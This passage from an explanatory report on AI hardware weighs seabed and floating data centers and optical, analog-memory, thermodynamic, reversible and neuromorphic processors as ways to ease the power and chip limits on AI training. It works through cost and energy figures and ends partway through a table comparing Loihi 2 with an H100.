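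Efficient cooling matters more when a site cannot get additional electricity. With a gigawatt of electricity, a data center with Haikou's PUE could run 772 megawatts of computers, and one with Shanghai's could run 870, or 13 percent more. The sea also stays cool on hot afternoons, when a site on land needs extra generation for cooling.

A developer can get most of these benefits by building on the shore. According to Kshetri, the SIN01 data center at Sines in Portugal pumps in water from the Atlantic and returns it about 1°C warmer. Because the data center is on land, technicians can still reach a broken server.

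### Floating data centers

Floating designs are also meant to solve the power problem. The American startup Panthalassa builds steel buoys called nodes, shaped like upright lollipops, with a long tube hanging down into the water. As a node bobs in the waves, it forces water up into a pressurized reservoir, and the water spins a turbine on its way out. The electricity runs AI chips in a sealed compartment cooled by the sea, and satellites carry the results to land. The node steers itself and has no anchor or cable.

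Panthalassa raised $140 million in May 2026 but has built little so far. The prototypes it launched in 2021 and 2024 tested power generation and carried no data center equipment, according to Latitude Media's *Are Thiel-funded floating data centers enough to make wave energy pencil* (2026), though a later account in The Jerusalem Post says they also tested onboard computing. The third prototype, Ocean-3, carries graphics processors and will generate about 30 kilowatts. At the start of December it had reached its last stop before heading out to sea, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Floating power plant, AI data center to launch off Washington coast*.

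Several other companies plan to put data centers at sea. *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters* (TechSpot, 2026) describes some of these plans, and *The Ocean May Be the Next Home for AI Data Centers* (Curry, 2026) describes another.

| Project | Built or tested | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Panthalassa, Pacific | Two prototypes at sea; 30-kilowatt Ocean-3 about to sail | 200-kilowatt Ocean-4 in 2027 |
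| Mocean Energy, Scotland | 10-kilowatt wave generator, tested for 13 months | 500-kilowatt nodes in clusters of up to 100 megawatts |
| Yokohama, Japan | Computers in containers on a solar-powered platform, on trial until March 2027 | No larger version announced |
| Keppel, Singapore | Under construction | Four-story floating data center, opening in 2028 |
| Aikido, Norway | No pod in operation when announced in March 2026 | 100-kilowatt pod under a wind turbine |
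| DeepGreen, United States | Applications for permits to study two sites | Seabed data centers powered by tides |

Mocean's chief executive has set a target of one gigawatt within five years, which is 100,000 times the output of the generator it tested.

Panthalassa's cost estimate is the strongest part of its case. The company expects a full-size node of up to a megawatt to cost $1 million to $1.5 million, including its power supply. The estimate leaves out logistics and maintenance, and it cannot include the AI chips, which cost tens of millions of dollars per megawatt. If the estimate is right, a node would cost about $9 million less per megawatt than an ordinary building. That is nearly a fifth of the cost of a complete AI data center, which is about $50 million per megawatt, and far more than free cooling could save. But the saving would be lost if calm seas, storms and repairs kept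 the chips idle a fifth of the time. At the 200 kilowatts planned for Ocean-4, a node at the same price would save only about half as much per megawatt.

Most companies that have tried wave power since the 1990s have closed or changed business, two of them in 2025. Bryson Robertson, an engineer who directs an energy institute at the University of Victoria, told Latitude Media that these companies usually had money for only one or two prototypes, so they could not learn from a failure. Panthalassa can afford more attempts. Robertson has no doubt that a node can survive at sea, since ships do, but he expects the technology to take time.

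### Could a large training run move to sea?

The run of 10^26 FLOP described earlier needs 170 megawatts for 29 days. At the same efficiency, it would take almost six years on the 2.3 megawatts now running off Shanghai, and about seven months on the full 24 megawatts. To match a one-gigawatt site, HiCloud would have to sink about 435 modules of the present size, or 140 to 200 of the next size.

HiCloud told Scientific American that the first phase could do the equivalent of training GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, in a day. That seems optimistic, since a 2.3-megawatt cluster of H100s would need about a week to train its predecessor, GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-3.5. The module is also designed for 198 racks, which leaves less than 12 kilowatts for each, while one rack of current AI chips uses around ten times as much.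 The module suits smaller jobs, and its customers use it for data labeling and developing language models.

Data links are a smaller obstacle on the seabed than on the surface. Short fiber cables could join neighboring modules much as they join buildings on a campus. Floating nodes that communicate by satellite could not exchange gradients fast enough for ordinary training. Tom's Hardware's *Palantir co-founder Peter Thiel backs $140M wave-powered AI data center startup* describes Ocean-3 as a platform for inference. Robertson estimates that a few miles of power cable to shore would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A small project could not afford that, but it is less than 2% of the price of a gigawatt data center.

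Repairs are harder because sinking and raising Natick's vessel each took a full day and required unusually calm seas. Microsoft switched failed servers off instead, which works when few of them fail, but AI chips fail often. Meta's H100 cluster had about 17 unexpected interruptions a year for every 100 chips, and about 78 percent of them had confirmed or suspected hardware causes. If a quarter of those hardware faults required a new part, a sealed vessel would lose about 3 percent of its chips a year, and more if one dead chip disabled a whole server. Nitrogen might lower that rate, but Natick did not test racks of AI chips. Chinese engineers are working on ways to repair modules in place, according to the patent study that 观察者网 reports.

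Salt water corrodes metal, and marine life grows on surfaces left in it. After two years, Natick's vessel had only a thin coat of algae and barnacles, with some large sea anemones in its base. Picano and Niyato warn in *Surveying the Evolution from Offshore Data Centers to Autonomous Oceanic Computing* that such growth gradually changes how well a surface sheds heat. They also cite work showing that marine heat waves, periods of unusually warm water, leave submerged computers with less margin for cooling.

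A small data center in the sea warms the water around it only slightly. Microsoft's researchers calculated a rise of a few thousandths of a degree meters downstream of a Natick vessel, and HiCloud reports less than 1°C for its modules. A one-gigawatt site, however, would need about 245 cubic meters of seawater a second to keep the rise to 1°C, several times the average flow of the Thames in London. An open coast with strong currents could supply that, but a shallow bay might not. The warming matters because warmer water holds less of the oxygen that marine animals need.

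Moving offshore replaces one set of permits with another. DeepGreen has had to ask the federal government for permission even to study its sites. McDermott (2026) reported in *Wave energy site opens in Oregon, but no energy devices have arrived* that a large test site opened off Oregon in August 2026 with no devices in the water because their developers faced federal delays. The Trump administration has also spent nearly $4 billion buying back leases to stop offshore wind projects, so an American company could not easily copy the Shanghai design. Panthalassa's nodes are supposed to need no permit because they have no anchor or cable, but Picano and Niyato say such fleets still face unresolved legal questions.

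### When power would justify the move

A site at sea makes the most sense when finished chips would otherwise sit idle for lack of electricity. A company can rent out a gigawatt of compute for $10 billion to $13 billion a year, so 24 megawatts would bring in $240 million to $310 million a year. That is slightly more than the whole budget of the Shanghai project. If the owner had already bought the chips, starting a year earlier could pay for the structure.

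The site needs an existing supply of electricity, though. Near Shanghai, a wind farm stood just offshore. Power use in the surrounding Lingang district rose by nearly 30 percent in the first five months of 2026, mostly because of data centers, according to Caixin Global's *Beneath the Sea China Tests the Future of AI Power* (2026). In Singapore the shortage is of land, which gives Keppel a good reason to build on water.

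The argument is weaker for a one-gigawatt data center. Offshore turbines produce on average less than half of their maximum output, so the data center would need a wind farm of more than two gigawatts, plus another power source for calm days. If that source is the onshore grid, the developer again has to wait in the queue for a connection. Where gas is available, engines on land cost about $5 billion per gigawatt and are much easier to repair.

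Drifting nodes would avoid the queue. Clay Dumas, a Panthalassa investor, told the Wall Street Journal that the only question limiting growth is "Can we build a bigger factory?" That factory would have to be very large. The estimates behind Musk's warning about 2027 imply that chips drawing at least 5 gigawatts will have nowhere to run that year, and housing one gigawatt of them would take 5,000 nodes the size of Ocean-4.

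## The case for processors that compute with light or in analog memory

Some engineers argue that digital chips use too much energy switching transistors and moving numbers along wires, and that other physical processes can multiply matrices, the main calculation in AI, with much less energy. Optical processors multiply with light, and analog memory arrays multiply inside the cells that store the model. Both are analog devices, which represent a number by a physical quantity, such as brightness or voltage, instead of a string of 0s and 1s.

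### The energy of calculating and of moving data

Engineers measure the energy used per operation in picojoules, or trillionths of a joule. A processor that uses 1 picojoule per operation performs a trillion operations a second for each watt.

| What the hardware does | Picojoules |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation in an H100 | 0.52 |
| One 32-bit operation on a 7 nm chip | 1.31 |
| Move one bit 1 millimeter within a memory chip | 0.2 |
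| Move one bit from memory bonded directly to the processor | 0.2 to 0.35 |
| Move one bit from HBM | 3.4 to 11.7 |
| Move one bit from memory elsewhere on the circuit board | About 12 |

*From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) gives the H100 figure and the highest HBM figure. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) gives the 7 nm figure, and *RPU* (2026) gives the lowest HBM figure and the energy per millimeter. The figures for bonded memory and the circuit board come from slides by AMD and the chip startup d-Matrix, which Stanford (2026) published.

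The estimates for HBM probably differ because they cover different parts of a bit's journey. Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, provide a measurement. They read data as fast as they could from the memory of three Nvidia H200 processors, which drew 248 watts on average at 4.52 terabytes a second:

248 ÷ (4.52 × 10^12 × 8) = 6.9 picojoules per bit

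Fetching one 16-bit parameter from HBM takes about 110 picojoules, while multiplying by it and adding the result takes about 1. A chip that fetches each parameter to process a single token therefore uses about a hundred times as much energy on fetching as on arithmetic. This is close to what happens when a model writes an answer for one user.

In training, a chip can use each parameter it fetches for thousands of tokens. Even at 1,000 tokens, the fetch takes 0.11 picojoules per use, so the memory argument is much weaker for training than for inference. Arithmetic uses more energy. At 0.52 picojoules per operation, it would draw 520 of the H100's 700 watts at peak speed, and about 210 watts at the 40 percent of peak that Meta sustained. A processor whose arithmetic used no energy could therefore save between 30 and 75 percent of the chip's power during training, if the chip draws its full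 700 watts in both cases.

Better chip manufacturing reduces this energy use slowly. Between the 45 nm and 7 nm generations, the energy needed for arithmetic fell by a factor of 2.1 to 4.3, but the energy needed to drive a wire of a given length fell by less than a factor of two, according to *Exstill* (2026). Memory speed is also falling behind processor speed. ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports Micron's claim that AI processors get about three times faster every two years while the bandwidth of HBM less than doubles.

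Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, agrees that new factories help little, but he thinks digital designers can still improve number formats and chip layouts, and that non-silicon computing is not yet competitive. In *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (Dally, 2026), he says Nvidia's processors became 5,000 times faster in 12 years, with only a factor of three coming from the manufacturing process and a factor of 32 from shorter numbers. Digital designers are also reducing the energy needed to move data. d-Matrix has bonded memory to a processor and measured 0.35 picojoules per bit, about a twentieth of the figure for the H200.

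### How light multiplies

Microsoft's analog optical computer represents numbers by the brightness of light. Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, in *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, published in Nature in 2025, describe how it works:

1. Each of 16 tiny LEDs shines with a brightness that represents one input number.
2. Lenses spread the light of each LED across one row of pixels in a light modulator, a panel like those in projectors.
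3. Each pixel lets through a fraction of the light that represents one weight, a parameter of the model. A pixel that passes half the light multiplies the input by 0.5.
4. A light sensor under each column collects the light from all its pixels, which adds up the products.
5. A second panel handles negative weights, and analog circuits subtract its results.
6. The circuits apply a simple curve to each sum and send the results back to the LEDs.

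One loop takes about 20 nanoseconds. The machine repeats it until the numbers stop changing, and only then converts the answer to digital form.

Other designs use interference. A device called a Mach-Zehnder interferometer splits a laser beam into two paths and slightly delays the light in one of them, which shifts its phase. Where the paths rejoin, wave crests that line up reinforce each other, and crests that meet troughs cancel out. The phase shift φ determines how much of the light leaves through one of the two exits:

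share of light = cos²(φ ÷ 2)

With no phase shift, all the light leaves through one exit. A shift of 90 degrees lets half of it through that exit, which multiplies the input by 0.5, and a shift of 180 degrees lets none through. *General-Purpose Photonic Computing Primitive for Contemporary Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a newer design that encodes both of the numbers being multiplied as phase shifts. Sensors compare the light at the two exits, so the result can be negative.

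In an optical processor, the multiplication itself uses almost no energy because the light passes through the device anyway. Most of the energy goes to the lasers, the electronics that keep each part at the right setting, and the converters between digital and analog form. Larger matrices use less conversion energy per multiplication. For example, a block of 128 × 128 weights performs 16,384 multiplications with 128 input and 128 output conversions, or 64 multiplications per conversion.

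But a large model like Llama 3.1 405B would need about 25 million such blocks. An optical processor with only a few has to keep loading new weights from ordinary memory, which takes as much energy per bit as it does on a digital chip.

### How an analog memory array multiplies

An analog memory array avoids that traffic by computing with the weights where they are stored. The array is a grid of input and output wires with a memory cell at each crossing. Each cell stores a weight as its conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is its conductance times the voltage across it, so the cell multiplies its weight by that voltage. The currents from all the cells on an output wire add together.

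Suppose an array has four cells with these conductances, in microsiemens:

| | Output wire A | Output wire B |
|---|---|---|
| Input wire 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Input wire 2 | 1 | 4 |

The system applies 0.3 volts to wire 1 and 0.1 volts to wire 2. The output currents, in microamps, are:

A: 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.7

B: 3 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.3

It then applies 0.2 volts to both input wires:

A: 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.6

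B: 3 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.4

These four currents are the product of two 2 × 2 matrices:

[2 1; 3 4] × [0.3 0.2; 0.1 0.2] = [0.7 0.6; 1.3 1.4]

A practical array has hundreds of wires in each direction and performs all the multiplications for one set of inputs at once. It usually stores a negative weight as the difference between two cells.

The answer is only as accurate as the cells' conductances. If the first cell drifts from 2 to 2.1 microsiemens, the first result becomes 0.73 instead of 0.70. Every small disturbance changes an analog chip's answer slightly, whereas a digital chip makes an error only if the disturbance is large enough to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0.

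### Results so far

The most capable optical processor is one that the startup Lightmatter described in Nature in April 2025. It has four optical cores of 128 × 128 weights and two digital control chips made on a 12 nm process, according to *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025). It sorted small photographs into ten classes with 86.4 percent accuracy. Running BERT-tiny, a language model of a few million parameters, it classified film reviews as positive or negative with 83.2 percent accuracy. It also played Atari games. In each case it ran an already trained model and did no training.

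To get enough precision, the processor gives each block of numbers a shared scale factor and amplifies weak signals before converting them to digital form. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* puts its speed at 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light:

79.6 ÷ 65.5 = 1.2 picojoules per operation

Dumé (2025), in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*, reported that this chip and another from Singapore matched electronic chips in raw performance. But it would take fifteen Lightmatter processors to match the peak speed of one H100, and they would draw about 1,200 watts instead of 700. At its peak, the H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules per operation, including its memory. It is made with a much newer process and benefits from decades of digital design, so a second optical generation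 could narrow the gap.

Microsoft's machine is much smaller. It holds 256 weights at 9-bit precision, or 4,096 if it processes them in 16 groups, one after another. With 4,096 weights, it recognized handwritten digits with about 98 percent accuracy. In the 256-weight version, an ordinary computer first reduced each image from 784 numbers to 16, a step that itself used 12,544 weights. Microsoft trained the model on a digital simulation of the machine and used the hardware only for inference.

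Kalinin and colleagues project, but have not measured, an efficiency of 500 trillion operations a second per watt, over 100 times that of leading graphics processors at 8-bit precision. They assume 25 miniature modules with 100 million weights running at 2 gigahertz. The present machine is far smaller and 40 times slower, completing a loop 50 million times a second.

IBM has done the best-known analog work on language models. Analog errors would normally degrade a model trained on digital chips, so Büchel and colleagues at IBM retrained language models with such errors added, which made the models tolerate them. This work and similar studies covered models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, according to *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026). The team did the retraining on digital chips, and analog hardware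 would only run the retrained models. Büchel's team also found that mixture-of-experts models suit stacked analog arrays better than ordinary models do, because being able to store many weights helps most when few are in use at a time.

In June 2026 the German company Q.ANT ran a diffusion model, a type used to generate images, on its optical processor (Photonics Online, *Q.ANT Runs Generative AI On Photonic Hardware*). In November it used light to calculate Fourier transforms, which split a signal into waves, as part of running a large language model. Peddie (2026) reports in *Q.ANT brings Fourier transforms into light* that an AMD graphics processor shared the work, and that Q.ANT plans commercial systems for the second half of 2027. The demonstration shows that the two kinds of processor can work together, but how much energy the optical processor can save depends on its share of the work.

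Analog memory chips are aimed at small devices. TetraMem has finished designing a chip that holds up to 64 million 4-bit parameters, with a target of 50 to 80 trillion operations a second per watt (Peddie, 2026, *TetraMem 12nm analog chip*). EnCharge is aiming for 200 trillion operations a second at 8.25 watts, or 24 trillion per watt, on a small plug-in card (Peddie, 2026, *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*). A digital research chip from Nvidia exceeds both analog targets, reaching 100 trillion per watt under favorable conditions, with 4-bit numbers, half of them zeros.

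### Why training is harder

Training changes weights by tiny amounts. If a cell represents weights from −1 to 1 with 4 bits, its 16 levels are about 0.13 apart. An update of 0.0001 is too small to register, since it would take about 1,300 such updates in the same direction to reach the next level. With Microsoft's 9 bits, it would still take about 39.

Analog hardware needs much more energy to compute with higher precision. Photons arrive at random, and an optical processor needs four times as much light to halve the relative noise this causes. Each additional bit of precision halves the error the processor can tolerate, so going from 8 bits to 16 could take 4^8, or about 65,000, times as much light. A digital multiplier needs only about four times as much energy for the same change. Lightmatter therefore sees the industry's move to 4-bit numbers as its opportunity, but that move helps inference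 more than training.

Memory cells also respond unevenly. A pulse that raises a weight may change it by 1 unit, while a pulse that lowers it changes it by 1.5. If the gradients alternate between up and down, the weight should stay the same, but it drifts downward by half a unit with each pair of pulses. Every cell behaves a little differently, so the system cannot apply the same correction to all of them.

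Repeated writing also wears out memory cells. If Llama 3.1 trained on 16 trillion tokens in batches of 16 million, it went through about a million training steps. An array that updated its weights at every step would write to each cell about a million times during one run. Flash memory, which some analog chips use, typically lasts for 100,000 writes at most.

An array gains less from updating its weights in place as the cluster grows. To synchronize gradients, each array must convert them to digital form, send them over the network and convert the result back. The system must also store the results of the forward pass until the backward pass needs them. *Architecture-Level Modeling of Photonic Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (2024) treats conversion and memory access as major overheads that can outweigh the benefits of optical arithmetic.

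### Ways around the training problem

IBM researchers developed Tiki-Taka, a family of training algorithms for cells whose upward and downward steps are uneven. One array collects gradients and another holds the weights. An uneven cell tends to drift toward the level at which its upward and downward steps are equal. Tiki-Taka treats that level as zero in the first array, so random gradients fade while consistent ones build up. The system regularly reads the first array and transfers the result to the second.

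A later version adds up the readings in digital memory until they are large enough to change a cell, and periodically reverses the signs so that errors in the zero level cancel out. *Assessing the Performance of Analog Training for Transfer Learning* (2025) tests this approach on an image-recognition model, though a large language model would be far more demanding. The approach makes imperfect cells more usable, but the digital memory and extra transfers use part of the energy saved.

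A more modest approach is to train only a small addition to a finished model. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) kept the original weights fixed in analog arrays and trained small extra matrices. They also accumulated small updates until they were large enough for the cells to register. This improved language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters under analog errors. This approach would let a company adapt a model on analog hardware, but digital chips would still do the pretraining, which takes far more compute.

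Optical designers can work around low precision by representing each number by its remainders. For example, the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 identify any whole number from 0 to 14. To multiply 3 by 4, the processor multiplies their remainders separately and gets 0 for division by 3 and 2 for division by 5, which together identify 12. Light suits this method because its phase returns to zero after a full turn, just as a remainder returns to zero at each multiple of the divisor. *Mirage* (2023) proposes a training processor based on this method. The processor needs several optical calculations for each multiplication, and its weights still come from ordinary memory.

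Optical hardware has trained very small networks. *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency* (MIT EECS, 2024) describes one such chip, and *120 GOPS Photonic Tensor Core in Thin-film Lithium Niobate* (2023) presents another design meant for both inference and training. Neither handles networks close to the size of a large language model.

Analog processors could help training indirectly by taking over inference, including the inference in reinforcement learning, and freeing digital chips for training. But analog noise can make inference less accurate. A language model stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens while it writes an answer, and *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) finds that noise in the results for the first and most recent tokens does the most damage.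 A chip could keep those results in digital memory. Another option is to use diffusion language models, which revise many words over several rounds. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) finds that they lose less accuracy from errors in analog weights than models that write one token at a time.

### Which designs would add to the supply of chips

Analog processors made in factories that don't already supply AI could be valuable while advanced chips and HBM are scarce, even if they saved no energy.

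| Design | Manufacturing | Where it keeps the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter's processor | 12 nm control chips, optical chips and dense 3D packaging | Ordinary memory, loaded into the optical cores |
| TetraMem's chips | 12 nm and 22 nm | Analog cells on the chip |
| Microsoft's optical computer | LEDs, light modulators, sensors and analog electronics | Pixels of the light modulator |

All three could avoid the most advanced processes and the EUV machines those processes require. TetraMem's and Microsoft's designs also need no HBM for the weights, so they are the better candidates for new supply. However, they need enough hardware to hold the entire model. Llama 3.1 405B has about 6,300 times as many parameters as one TetraMem chip can hold. Kalinin and colleagues expect a model with 2 billion weights to need 1,000 optical modules, so Llama would need about 200,000, each around 4 centimeters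 across.

Lightmatter's approach uses fewer parts but still depends on separate memory and advanced packaging. To run a large language model as fast as a current digital chip, its processor would need similar memory bandwidth, and Lightmatter would probably have to compete for the same supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

New designs also take years to reach mass production. Live Science's *Scientists say they've eliminated a major AI bottleneck* reports an estimate that an optical method from Aalto University could become part of major AI platforms in three to five years. If recent growth rates continued, conventional chip production would by then be 16 to 100 times as large as it is now. A factory that made small analog chips for phones would free little capacity for training in that time.

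### Using light to connect chips

Light is already useful for carrying data between chips, which is much easier than computing with it. A data link only has to distinguish 0s from 1s, and software or circuits can detect and correct mistakes, whereas an optical processor has to measure many levels of brightness accurately.

Data centers have long used optical fiber between racks, but copper still connects the chips within many racks. Nvidia's NVL72 uses electrical cables to join 72 processors into a scale-up domain, a group of chips with links fast enough that they can work almost as one machine. Each processor can exchange 1.8 terabytes a second with the others. Dally explains that Nvidia packs the chips tightly because fast signals fade in long electrical cables. Optical links could extend such a group over several racks and lose less energy than electrical cables do.

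Lightmatter itself now concentrates on these connections. In *Building What Comes Next*, the company says it showed four racks of production hardware in 2025, including its Passage M1000, which places optical links directly beneath the processors. Lightmatter says that sending 16 colors of light through one fiber lets it carry eight times as much data in the same space as existing products. Its partners for mass production are the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries and the packaging company Amkor.

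These links do not replace HBM or advanced processors, and they need advanced packaging of their own, but they let developers keep their digital chips and software. If faster connections had raised Meta's cluster from 40 to 50 percent of its peak speed, the same processors would have done 25 percent more training.

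## The case for processors based on noise, reversible logic or living neurons

Physics sets a minimum on the energy that ordinary computing needs, and today's chips use far more. Engineers are trying to narrow the gap with chips that use random noise to compute, recover energy from their circuits, or send occasional pulses as the brain does. One company sells a computer that contains living human neurons.

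### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit must release heat. Erasing sets the bit to 0 whatever it was before, and the lost information turns into disorder in the surroundings. The least heat this can release is:

k × T × ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^-21 joules

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is room temperature in kelvins.

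The 0.7 picojoules that an H100 uses per 16-bit operation at its peak is about 240 million times Landauer's limit. Much of the gap arises because the limit is for erasing a single bit, while the 0.7 picojoules is for a whole operation. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. It needs 16 gates, one to multiply each pair of digits, and 12 adders to sum the results, for a total of about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch in a given operation. A 16-bit multiplier needs about 16 times as many transistors. The H100 has 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle, because it also needs control circuits and supports other number formats.

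A reliable chip also cannot work at the limit, because random thermal motion would keep flipping its bits. Ho and colleagues assume that a dependable switch needs 10 to 350 times as much energy. The chip also uses energy to charge its wires whenever a signal changes, and this energy grows with the length of the wire and the square of the voltage.

They estimate from plausible ranges for all these quantities that ordinary chips could become about 207 times as efficient as the H100, with an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction (roughly 40 to 1,000 times). If efficiency keeps improving by 40 percent a year, a 207-fold gain would take about 16 years and be complete near the end of the 2030s. Progress could stall sooner, because the estimate mostly covers wires inside the arithmetic units and leaves out fetching data from separate memory. It also excludes chips that recover their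 energy. Still, any new kind of processor has to compete with ordinary chips, which probably have a lot of room to improve.

### Chips that use noise

Ordinary chips spend energy keeping random fluctuations from disturbing their bits. A thermodynamic chip uses those fluctuations to compute. Quanta Magazine's *Thermodynamic Computers Go With the (Energy) Flow* surveys the idea.

The American startup Extropic builds its chips from pbits, circuits whose voltage wanders randomly between two states. Extropic's *Thermodynamic Computing From Zero to One* (2025) explains that a control voltage sets how much time a pbit spends in each state. On a full chip, the neighboring pbits set it. Each neighbor counts as +1 or −1, multiplied by the strength of its connection, and s is the sum:

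probability of +1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2s))

If a pbit's two neighbors are both at +1 and its connections to them have strengths of 0.5 and −0.2, then s is 0.3 and the pbit will be at +1 about 65 percent of the time.

The chip updates its pbits repeatedly, and some patterns come up more often than others. Training adjusts the connections between them until the common patterns look like the training data, such as pictures of shoes and shirts. Reading the pbits then gives a new picture. A GPU instead calculates the probabilities by multiplying matrices and then draws random numbers.

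A single large network of pbits tends to get stuck because it can change an image of a shoe into one of a shirt, for example, only by passing through many unlikely patterns. In *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025) therefore chain several networks together, each of which removes some of the noise from an image.

Their paper is the source of Extropic's claim that its chips could use 10,000 times less energy than GPUs. The task was to generate tiny black-and-white images of clothing. The team trained the model on a GPU that simulated the chip, measured a real random-bit circuit, and calculated how much energy a complete chip would use. For small color photographs, they combined the pbits with a conventional neural network, and the estimated saving fell to about tenfold.

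Extropic has since designed a larger chip, Z1, with 269,568 pbits that each connect to 16 neighbors. It should draw less than a watt, and Extropic promises early access in 2027 (*From One to One Billion*, 2026). Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) estimates that Z1 and a helper chip could run a small language model using 14 to 139 times less energy than an H100, depending on how well the H100 is used. The model has four layers and 11.55 million parameters, not counting the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back.

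That estimate leaves out the final step, which scores each of about 50,000 possible next tokens. Including it on the helper chip raises Extropic's total from 0.29 to about 136 microjoules per token. At the rates Extropic assumes for the H100, the GPU's total with the same step would be about 132 microjoules at 10 percent utilization and 13 at full utilization, so Extropic's system would no longer save energy. If a GPU did the final step for both systems, the one with Z1 would use about 30 percent less energy. This step is a much smaller share of the work in a large model, so the problem should shrink with scale. However, the estimate also ignores the energy needed to move data between the two chips.

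Extropic has released a model of this type that runs on ordinary computers. *Z1T-0 (MLX)*, mlx-community's version for Apple machines, describes the text it generates as short and repetitive.

Measured savings on a large machine are more modest. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (2026) compares such a machine with a GPU on an optimization problem. The machine reached the target 17 to 25 times faster and used 3.6 to 5.1 times less energy. On a problem one-twentieth the size, an earlier machine used less than 2 percent of the GPU's energy. Neither machine was a dedicated chip like Z1, so such a chip could do better.

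Normal Computing, another startup, has a working thermodynamic chip called CN101. In *AI Inference Needs New Hardware* (Coles, 2026), the company reports that one chip generated handwritten digits and six together generated small color images, but it gives no measured energy use. ARIA, the British agency that funds part of the work, describes a thousandfold gain as a target and says it is unclear how far the approach can scale (*Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip*, 2026).

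With either company's approach, precision is a problem for training if the answer is an average of random samples. Each extra bit of precision takes four times as many samples, just as it takes four times as many photons in an optical processor. Extropic's estimate uses 32 samples for each value, which take 0.64 microseconds. Eight more bits would raise this to about 0.04 seconds if the chip drew the samples one after another. Pbits could help train models designed for them, because those models' gradients depend on how often pairs of pbits agree, but this would not help train an ordinary language model.

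### Chips that recover their energy

An ordinary AND gate takes in two bits and puts out one. An output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs, so the gate has lost information. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. Landauer's limit does not apply to a calculation that erases nothing, so such a calculation could in principle use less energy than the limit.

The practical gain today comes from recovering electrical charge. An ordinary chip charges a wire to represent a 1 and then drains the charge, losing its energy as heat. The British startup Vaire raises the voltage gradually and then recovers much of the charge, using a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth like a pendulum.

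Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives recovery factors of 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder. If the factor is the energy an ordinary circuit would use divided by the energy this one used, the adder saved:

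1 − 1 ÷ 1.41 = 29 percent

A factor of 1.41 is about what ordinary AI chips gain in one year. The result matters mainly because it shows that a chip can recover more energy than its resonator loses. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe, in *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy*, that the company put most of its effort into the resonator and kept the logic simple. The chip had only adders and shift registers, which pass bits along a row.

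Larger savings require slower chips. Earley told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts the energy a chip uses to a quarter, so two slower chips do the work of one fast chip on half the power. Quanta Magazine (2025) points out that using more, slower chips suits AI, which already divides its work among many processors, and that cooler chips could be placed closer together.

Buying more chips to save power is a poor trade at current prices. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. Buying a second chip to halve the electricity bill would cost $30,000 and save $1,500. A tenfold saving in power would take ten times as many chips, which is a further problem while chip factories are the bottleneck. Reversible computing makes more sense if chips become cheap and power stays scarce, or if companies can make the extra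 chips in older factories. Vaire made its Ice River chip on a 22 nm process and ran it at 500 megahertz, while an H100 runs at about 1,800.

Reversible chips are digital, so unlike pbits they could offer the precision training needs. Vaire still has to design a full processor. Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* describes a small team with seed funding and early silicon meant as a proof of concept. AI Infra Summit's *Vaire Computing* mentions production chips this decade, and Vaire expects all computation to be reversible in 15 years.

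### Brain-inspired chips

Neurons in the brain communicate with brief pulses and are silent most of the time. Neuromorphic chips imitate this with digital circuits. Each artificial neuron adds up incoming pulses and sends one of its own when the total passes a threshold. Silent artificial neurons use little energy, and each chip keeps its connection strengths next to the circuits that use them.

Intel's Loihi 2 has up to a million neurons and 120 million connections per chip. Intel combined 1,152 of the chips in Hala Point, a system at Sandia National Laboratories, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). China's Darwin Monkey has over two billion neurons and draws about 2,000 watts. These neurons are simple circuits, so counting them gives little indication of how large a language model such a machine could run.

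The largest language model with detailed published results on these chips appears to have 370 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapted a model that avoids matrix multiplication by limiting each weight to three values. Researchers had already trained it on GPUs, and Loihi 2 only ran it. The comparison covers one user at a time:

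| Task | Loihi 2 | H100 running the same model |
|---|---|---|
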